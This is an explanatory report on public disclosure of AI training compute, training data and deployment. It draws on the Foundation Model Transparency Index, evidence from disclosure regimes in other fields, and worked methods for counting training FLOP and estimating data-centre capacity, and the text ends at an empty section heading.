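# Public Disclosure of AI Computing Power, Training Data and Deployment: What It Would Require and What It Would Make Possible

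## What the three layers are and what is public today

Public disclosure in artificial intelligence means that the companies that build and run AI models publish facts about how the models are made and used. These facts fall into three layers. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Training data is the text, images, sound and video from which the model learns. Deployment is how people, firms and governments use the finished model. Companies publish some of this by choice, in technical reports and in the "system cards" that accompany new models, and some because the law requires it. Several of them used to publish more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) connects this decline with AI's change from a research discipline into a commercial market.

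### One answer, traced back

Suppose someone types a question into ChatGPT, and GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, writes the answer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines a model as the neural structure that machine learning produces, and a system as one or more models combined with other software to do a particular job. By these definitions, GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The question travels to a data centre, a building full of specialised chips, where the model computes a reply in a step called inference. ChatGPT does not show the user which data centre was used.

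The same model also runs in products with other names. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can reach it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's interface for software developers, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. A bank's help desk or a government office could be using it without its visitors knowing. The deployment layer covers which products use a model, how many people use those products, and what they use them for.

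OpenAI trained Astra by running a very long calculation that adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fit the training data. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, at its Stargate site in Texas. Nobody can calculate the total computation from that number without also knowing how long the run lasted and how fully it used the chips. The research group Epoch AI has still estimated the total, which Our World in Data gives as about 940 septillion calculations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. An error that large would put the true figure as low as about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or as high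 as about 3 × 10²⁸.

European Union law now requires a public summary of training data, so OpenAI has published one, the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. It confirms that OpenAI obtained private datasets from third parties and that they contain text, images, video and audio, but it names none of them. It describes the data as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which is too general for a novelist to find out whether her books are included.

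### Who sees a figure, and what the figure is about

Anyone can read a public disclosure, whereas restricted access means that a company shows information only to a regulator, an auditor or an approved researcher, under conditions. The difference matters particularly for compute. Ritchie points out that companies already have to know their training compute for regulatory reporting, so a handful of officials can see numbers that the public can't. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish rather little, and that its accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. A company can provide both kinds of access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, made a few internal metrics public and announced a plan to give outside evaluators access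 to systems and data that will stay closed to everyone else.

A disclosure may also describe a model, a company or a building, and a figure for one can seldom be converted into a figure for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model. At the company level, OpenAI has stated its total computing capacity in terms of electrical power, with roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It is the only leading developer to have published such a series, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Epoch has to estimate capacity for the others. It puts Google DeepMind's at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak performance of the whole stock. Much of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips between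 DeepMind, its cloud customers and everything else.

OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts does not show how much compute any one model took to train. Epoch estimates that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The total also does not show people living near a data centre how much water it draws. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Data centre operators hold the meter readings, which is why reporting laws tend to address them.

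### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the broadest measurement of what companies publish. ("Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a general model that others build products on.) Three editions have come out since 2023, the latest in December 2025.

It consists of 100 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens downstream. Nine items in the first group concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, how long the run took, the hardware, who provided it, the energy used, the carbon emitted, the water used, and how the developer splits compute between its teams. Another 20 concern data, including the five largest licensed sources and what the developer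 paid for them. The downstream items include usage by country and the five largest government contracts. A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing a number. For example, if a cloud provider holds the energy figures, the developer can earn the point by admitting that it lacks them and naming the provider.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports from public sources for six more that it thought too important to leave out. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, did not take part. Two team members independently scored every item. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to give its first response.

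The table gives each company's total and the share of points it earned on the topics where the industry as a whole publishes least.

| Company | Total | How data was acquired | Properties of the data | Compute | Usage | Impact | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 86% | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 86% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 20% | 71% | Company |
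| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 29% | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 29% | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 20% | 0% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 14% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 0% | 14% | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | Index team |
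| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 29% | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 25% | 29% | |

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), the researchers' own summary, identifies four subjects on which the entire industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models and how the models affect society. Ten of the thirteen companies published nothing on their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use. All thirteen published terms of use and a log of changes, which customers need and which help a company's lawyers.

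IBM earned every point available for data and compute. Wan and colleagues take the spread between companies as evidence that secrecy is mostly a choice, since nothing in the market stopped IBM. That is true, but IBM was disclosing details of a relatively inexpensive model. It put the model's total cost at about $10 million, and Writer, the only other company with full marks for compute, gave a figure of $7–8 million. Developers say least about the models that probably used the most compute, as Wan and colleagues observe. Google told them that a FLOP count, combined with details of the model's design and data, could let competitors work out its approach. IBM's example shows that a company can answer these questions, but not how much answering them would hurt Google's competitive position.

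### How far to trust the fall

The drop from 58 to about 40 in one year is partly due to developers disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and had emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For the newer model it submitted in 2025, it gave none of these figures, saying only that its cloud providers run sustainability and carbon-offset programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had reported as 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 2024. AI21 Labs still came third overall, so a developer can score respectably even after withholding information it used to disclose. OpenAI, which had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024, no longer named one.

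The headline average is much weaker evidence because the researchers changed the test between editions. Of the 100 items, 55 are new, 36 are reworked and only nine are unchanged, and several of the reworked items are deliberately harder. The researchers also scored a different set of companies, and the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) pulled the mean down by averaging under 22 points. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven fell, including Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. The average fall across those nine is five or six points, about a third of the published drop, and part of that must be due to the stricter items.

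A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. A company writing its own report can disclose information that outsiders would not have found, such as an organisation chart. But companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive. To separate these two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six items that depend on things already public, such as open weights or a change log. On those items the gap was smaller, with averages of 4.6 and 3.5 points. Companies that engaged with the team during the week for replies gained nearly ten points on average.

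Yes-or-no scoring can also miss how useful a disclosure is. The index lists Meta among the companies that became less transparent because in 2024 it gave a number of chips (16,000 Nvidia A100s) and in 2025 only a type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. But chip-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating the size of a training run. The index is good evidence of how little companies publish, but the individual cases are a safer guide than the average score to whether disclosure is improving.

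### What has changed since

The index scored OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. Compute disclosure is no better for those newer models. In December 2026, Ritchie found no directly reported training compute figure for any of the leading models on her timeline, and almost all of those from the past year lacked even an outside estimate. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch counts as notable have no figure.

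A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone run the model but need not explain what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data description that the standard definition of open source calls for.

Slightly more company-level information is now public. Anthropic's September metrics included a breakdown of its research compute for one week in July 2026, in which safety work took about 6% and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose the week, and these figures are percentages rather than absolute amounts of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter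 of 2026. The new European summaries have made slightly more information public in the data layer, and *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article published by Tech Policy Press, found that small open-source teams had produced some of the good summaries.

### Who is asking

The people who want more disclosure want different things. Residents near a data centre want to know how much electricity and water it uses before their bills go up. Authors want to know whether a developer copied their work and whom it paid; Anthropic settled one lawsuit over copying for $1.5 billion. Researchers like Ritchie want training compute figures, which would help show whether AI is improving through better methods or through more chips, which factories and power grids limit. Firms that build on somebody else's model take on its risks, so they ask about its data and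 testing. Google objects that all of this information would also interest competitors. Regulators need enough detail to enforce rules, which a confidential filing may provide. Safety groups care most about what developers do with their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run and publish how much of its compute goes to making models more capable. Advocates of disclosure also disagree about who should see the information. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out one scheme in which nearly all AI research, including code, is open to the public, and another in which it stays inside a guarded perimeter with American and Chinese auditors, and outsiders get redacted reports.

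## Choosing what to disclose

A company could publish hundreds of facts about its models, but most readers would have no use for most of them. One way to choose is to ask which fact would change a particular person's decision. A town councillor voting on a data centre needs to know the site's peak electricity demand before the vote. The operator's worldwide carbon total, published the following spring, would not help. An author deciding whether to sue needs to know whether a developer copied her book. She could already have guessed that the training data includes some copyrighted works, so a disclosure that general would not help her decide.

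In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) worked backwards like this through eight American disclosure systems, from food labels to notices of factory closures, to find out why some changed what companies did while others mostly produced paperwork. Three of the four researchers developed the argument in an influential book, *Full Disclosure* (2007).

### The action cycle

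Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a six-step loop, which they call the action cycle. A government sets up a disclosure rule, companies publish new information, users take it in and act on it, and companies notice what users did and change their own conduct. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are a simple example. An inspector scores a restaurant on a 100-point checklist, and the owner has to display the resulting A, B or C in the window. When diners see a C and eat elsewhere, the owner notices the drop in sales and cleans the kitchen.

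Disclosure changes what companies do only if users consider the information in choices they already make, and companies consider users' reactions in choices they already make. Users need useful information that they can understand and that reaches them when and where they decide. Companies need to be able to notice users' response and act on it. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years can't react quickly to a fall in sales. A hospital that doesn't track patients' worries about medical errors may never notice them.

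Even when people and companies respond to disclosure, it can fail to achieve its purpose. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, which depended heavily on people eating less saturated fat. A shopper who uses the label to choose low-calorie cookies that are high in saturated fat does not advance that aim. Companies can also respond in ways that don't serve a rule's purpose, sometimes deliberately. American power plants have to report their greenhouse gases if they emit more than 25,000 tons. A paper described by the Niskanen Center found that companies with plants on both sides of that threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them at the plants that didn't. An AI disclosure rule with a size threshold would give companies a similar reason to move work to smaller sites.

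### What disclosure did in other fields

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurant grading in Los Angeles County, which began in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. According to Fung and colleagues' summary, they found that mandatory grades raised hygiene scores by 5.3%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the illness figure was cited in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

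Ho and colleagues had intended to build on that figure. They were designing a trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle and planned to judge it by hospital admissions, but admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. They then extended the Los Angeles data from five years to 26, covering 1983 to 2009 with one year missing. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, with admissions in Los Angeles peaking around 1994. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so it covered only the decline. When Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical model to neighbouring counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found the same "effect". It disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties and let food-borne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends.

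In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the fall in illness relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have benefited neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The illness result now looks too weak to support a general case for disclosure.

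Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, and there is other evidence that diners respond to the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A special alert on the worst offenders cut them by a further 9%. The Transparency Policy Project, the research group behind *Full Disclosure*, reports that inspectors in San Diego also responded, by inflating grades.

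There is firmer evidence from drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any breach of the legal limits. Large suppliers must mail it to every household, but small ones in Massachusetts could instead post a copy and provide it on request. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) matched similar suppliers across the country and found that health-based violations fell by about 33%, an effect that lasted at least four years. In this national study, whether suppliers disclosed by newspaper,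 mail or internet made little reliable difference.

It is less clear why suppliers improved. They had little reason to fear losing sales, because their customers can't switch to another supplier and drink so little of the water they buy that a move to bottled water would barely matter. Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, thought that suppliers feared political trouble. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Using the national data, Baker and colleagues found that suppliers responded much the same way whatever their customers' demographics or politics. Pressure from customers therefore seemed unlikely, and the researchers now suspect instead that measuring and reporting led suppliers to fix their own processes. They had no data to test this, or to check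 whether suppliers had timed their samples to avoid detecting violations, as earlier research had found some doing.

If Baker and colleagues are right, a disclosure rule can work with very few readers, which the action cycle would not predict. But water suppliers were reporting breaches of a legal limit, and managers knew what counted as an improvement. A FLOP count has no comparable limit or standard of improvement, so a developer that publishes a large one has done nothing wrong and may even be proud of it.

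The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to what many people want from AI companies, because it requires factories to publish a quantity. Each year, they report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. National releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures were published. In another study they cite, the 40 firms with the most abnormal share-price reactions later cut their emissions more than the 40 largest polluters did.

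It is unclear how much of the 43% was due to disclosure. *Regulating Pollution through Information Disclosure* points out that release data exist only for facilities that have to report, so there is no way to see what would have happened without the rule. Some companies merely changed how they estimated their releases, and others switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more toxic. Releases were also measured in pounds, so a mild irritant counted the same as a carcinogen, and newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight. This gave managers a reason to cut weight rather than danger. Home buyers, for whom the figures might have mattered most, seem to have ignored them. Legislators and regulators did use them, having wanted stricter rules for years without the data to support them. Progress then slowed from about 7% a year in the first five years to 2% in the next five. For 2023,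 the US Environmental Protection Agency counted 3.3 billion pounds from 21,669 facilities, little changed over the past few years.

### What went with success

Fung and colleagues rate three of their eight systems highly effective: company accounts, restaurant grades and mortgage reports. They rated the restaurant grades before the Los Angeles data were reanalyzed. In all three systems, users had a real alternative or some power over the company. Workers who received 60 days' notice of a factory closure had neither, and the notice did little for them. Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania failed for a similar reason. People rarely plan a hospital stay, their insurance limits where they can go, and they trust their doctor and friends more than published death rates.

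The mortgage reports are probably the best guide for AI. American banks publish their home lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Community groups used these figures to build public cases against particular banks, though borrowers didn't use them to choose a bank. The groups had leverage because regulators considered a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another. Home loans to black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000. The reports explain at most part of that rise, because low interest rates and a good economy helped, and most of the growth in minority lending came from lenders outside the merger rule. Still, the reports gave organised groups usable facts shortly before an official had to make a decision.

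Few people will choose a chatbot by its water consumption, so they are more likely to benefit from that figure if a residents' association or a newspaper can take it to a planning hearing. Timing also matters. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* reports a North Carolina study in which warnings about less severe water violations raised bottled-water sales by 40% if they arrived within a day, while later warnings had no effect.

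### Three gaps in the rules for AI data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to the laws on training data and finds three places where they fall short. The same test works for compute and deployment.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's goal and the disclosure it requires. California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material. Nearly every large model's data does, so an author can't learn from a truthful "yes" whether her own book was used. For that she needs a membership query, which checks whether a given document is in the dataset. Shen and colleagues match 14 such aims with the least disclosure that would serve each. A general description is enough for someone who wants to know whether a dataset contains any personal information. An auditor checking whether the data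 represents a whole population needs a large random sample or the dataset itself. Sometimes data is the wrong thing to disclose. Developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training, so a buyer worried about bias would learn more from tests of the finished model.

The enforcement gap lies between what a law demands and what anyone makes companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. An honest disclosure under the Californian law could also help a copyright holder sue, which may cost a developer far more than staying silent. (Food labels, the usual model for AI disclosure, have an enforcement problem of their own.)

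Even a precise and well-enforced rule can leave an impact gap, where companies disclose and nothing else changes. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to turn to because every developer trains on much the same internet data. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After American law required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. An AI developer could similarly declare that its training data may contain any kind of material.

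### The case against disclosure

Some critics think these gaps reflect more than poor drafting. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails as a general method. As Shen and colleagues summarize their work, most people find the flood of information neither understandable nor useful. American home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. But according to Ho and colleagues, Ben-Shahar and Schneider once held up the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an emblem of simplification, so the reanalysis weakens one of the few exceptions they allowed.

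This is a strong argument against addressing AI disclosures to ordinary consumers, but a weaker one against disclosure in general, because the water and mortgage reports seem to have worked without most customers studying them. Shen and colleagues conclude that rules should serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a complicated filing into something other people can use.

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) raises a deeper objection to the ideal of transparency. As *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises it, seeing a system is not the same as knowing it, the system may change while people look at it, and those people are often subject to its power. AI developers update models and connect them to new tools, so a description can be out of date within weeks. And someone wrongly refused a benefit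 by a government model could read its full technical documentation and still have no means of appeal.

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept most of this and reply that disclosure has to come with a way for people to act on it. Their example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs where workers originally had no way to share information about employers. Turkopticon, a tool built in response, let workers share reports of bad employers and act together to get better work. The reports helped because workers could refuse jobs. On this view, a disclosure law without a hearing, an appeal or a regulator able to act may achieve very little, and the record outside AI mostly supports this.

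The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute also warns of "transparency-washing", in which a technology company publishes a great deal and looks accountable but changes nothing of substance. If this satisfies legislators, disclosure is worse than useless because it takes the place of binding rules. OpenAI's summary of Astra's training data names none of the private datasets, which shows how little information a company can give and still satisfy a demand for openness. The best response is to give companies less choice about what to publish. Vague answers are easier to recognise when a rule specifies the data, the unit and the date, though companies can also defeat the purpose of a precise rule, as they did with the sesame labels.

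### Capabilities instead of inputs

Other critics want disclosure but think that compute and data are the wrong things to disclose. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argue that the public most needs to know what AI systems can do. The two had disagreed over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed that the public can't deliberate about AI policy if only a few companies know what is being built.

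One proposal has four measures. A company would tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the safety cases. Finally, the law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

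For a legislator worried about dangerous models, this list is better than a FLOP count because it addresses the danger directly and covers models that a company has built but not released. It also partly answers Google's objection that compute figures could help competitors work out its methods, since a company would disclose that it had reached a capability but not how.

The weakness is that each company writes its own safety plan and runs its own tests, which gives it some control over when the duty to disclose begins. A capability notice also comes after the fact, whereas figures on chips and training runs can give some warning beforehand. Those figures can also serve as a check, because if a company reports ten times the training compute and no new capability, outsiders have a reason to ask about its tests. None of the four measures would help an author find out whether her book was in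 the training data or help a resident understand a power bill, because they have different decisions to make and need facts about inputs.

### Eight questions

For each of eight decisions, the table lists the least information that would help. The AI developer doesn't always have that information. A household's electricity bill, for instance, depends on how much power a data centre draws and on how the utility divides the cost of new lines and power stations among its customers, so the utility has to disclose information as well.

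| Question | Decision it bears on | Datum | Unit | Frequency | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will my electricity bill rise? | Whether to oppose a permit or a new tariff | The site's peak demand, and who pays for new lines and power stations | Megawatts; dollars per year | Before the vote, then yearly | Public |
| Will the town run short of water? | Whether to attach conditions to a permit | Water drawn from each source, including in the driest month | Litres per month | Before the vote, then monthly | Public |
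| Was my book used? | Whether to sue or ask for a licence fee | Answer to a membership query | Yes or no per title | On request, for each model | Authors and other rights holders |
| Does the training data represent our patients? | Whether a hospital should buy a model | A random sample of the data, checked by an auditor | Share of records per patient group | Each major version | Auditor; summary for buyers |
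| Is AI improving through better methods or more chips? | How to forecast and regulate AI | Compute used for the final training run and for experiments | FLOP | Each release | Public |
| How much effort goes into making models more capable? | Whether to set limits on development | Total compute, divided by purpose | H100-equivalent hours; per cent | Quarterly | Public totals; auditors see the logs |
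| Did AI help decide my benefit claim? | Whether to appeal | The model's name and its part in the decision | One notice per decision | With each decision | The claimant; a general register for the public |
| Has a company built a dangerous new model? | Whether a government should step in | The capability reached and the test that showed it | One dated notice | When first observed | Public, with the company's name withheld if necessary |

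## Measuring and reporting computing power

Three of those eight questions require a compute figure, each in a different unit: FLOP for a training run, H100-equivalent hours for a company's total effort, and megawatts for a site.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can govern AI more effectively through compute than through data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and large training runs need thousands of them in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. They explored mandatory reporting by developers and cloud providers, among other policies, but warned that compute policies could leak sensitive commercial information. They also wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which was optimistic. The arithmetic is easy enough, but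 people disagree about what to include in it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found no standard method that covers different model designs and ways of training.

### Counting operations: Apertus 70B

Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its makers publish nearly everything about it, so outsiders can check the calculations. The larger model has 70 billion parameters (also called weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

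The usual rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens by six. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. For Apertus:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

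Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7% more than the rule of thumb gives. They used a short program that counts the operations in each part of the model. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. The rule of thumb leaves out these comparisons because they involve no parameters. At the passage length used here, 4,096 tokens, they add about 0.48 × 10²⁴ operations. The program also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a model of this type ignores. A stricter count would exclude those and come to about 6.5 × 10²⁴, though all three figures are defensible.

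Total computing power can also be estimated from the hardware. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips, which have a nominal peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed they would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but training never reaches the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The reported pace of 723 tokens per second per chip implies about 33% of the peak, which lowers the estimate to 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours but not the pace, and guessed 40%, would have estimated 8.5 × 10²⁴.

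Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both results, since a large gap would suggest that one of them is missing something.

Training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ at which extra duties begin under the EU's AI Act, and about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ that defines a "frontier model" in California. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶, is far above both thresholds, but the low end of its margin of error, about 3 × 10²⁵, is above only the EU's. A published figure would settle whether the model exceeds California's threshold, which outside estimates can't.

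### What the final run leaves out

A year after the first Apertus models, the same institutions released new versions that can also handle images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the existing 70B model on about 2 trillion more tokens. Based on the token counts and chip speeds in the training logs, this used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the model's lifetime total to roughly 7.8 × 10²⁴. A disclosure rule that covered only the latest run would capture about one-seventh of that total.

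Experiments can also leave a large gap between the compute used for headline runs and a project's total. The logged production runs for both sizes of Apertus 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project was allocated 9 million. The rest had to cover trial runs, evaluation and later stages of training, and the total doesn't show how much went to experiments. The headline runs may account for less than a quarter of the project's compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests that such gaps aren't limited to universities.

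Energy figures also depend on what they include. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give 5 gigawatt-hours for the original 70B model. Dividing that by 6 million GPU-hours gives about 830 watts per chip module, although the supercomputing centre had capped each module at 660 watts. The mismatch arises because the energy estimate assumes 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours, to allow for overheads that the 6 million figure excludes. The estimate also uses an assumed, not measured, draw of 560 watts per module and leaves out cooling. A reader could easily mistake either the energy figure or the GPU-hour figure for the total used to produce the model.

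The hardest question is what counts as training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹, so counting the self-play makes the total about 500 times larger. They would count it, because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training a different one. By the same reasoning, they would leave out the computation used to generate a synthetic dataset (text that one model writes to train another) if other developers could reuse it. The Commission's guidelines seem to differ, since PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the activities that developers have to count.

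### Estimating a data centre from outside

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders often start by studying data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then examining their cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

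At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit provided a check, because it stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's convention, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

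144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The estimates agree to within 1%. But 210.5 megawatts is the building's cooling capacity, and its computers draw somewhat less because the towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get "IT power", the most that the computing equipment can draw. By default, it assumes that a Google building's total power use at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity lies between those two figures. That would put the Omaha building's IT power between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

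The next step is from power to chips. Suppose that a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and contains only Nvidia B200 chips, in the version that Nvidia rates at 1,200 watts. Processors, memory, networking and other equipment raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

Each B200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. Each B200 therefore counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the whole site counts as about 121,000. With the same electrical power, the site could run only about 69,000 H100s. An outsider who knows the site's power exactly but mistakes the generation of chip can therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of 1.75. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner had recently bought.

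If those 121,000 H100-equivalents ran at 30% of their peak, they would reach the EU threshold in about 39 hours and California's in 16 days. In a year, a site like this could train dozens of models above the EU threshold or only answer users' questions, and the two uses would look the same in satellite images.

### How good these estimates are

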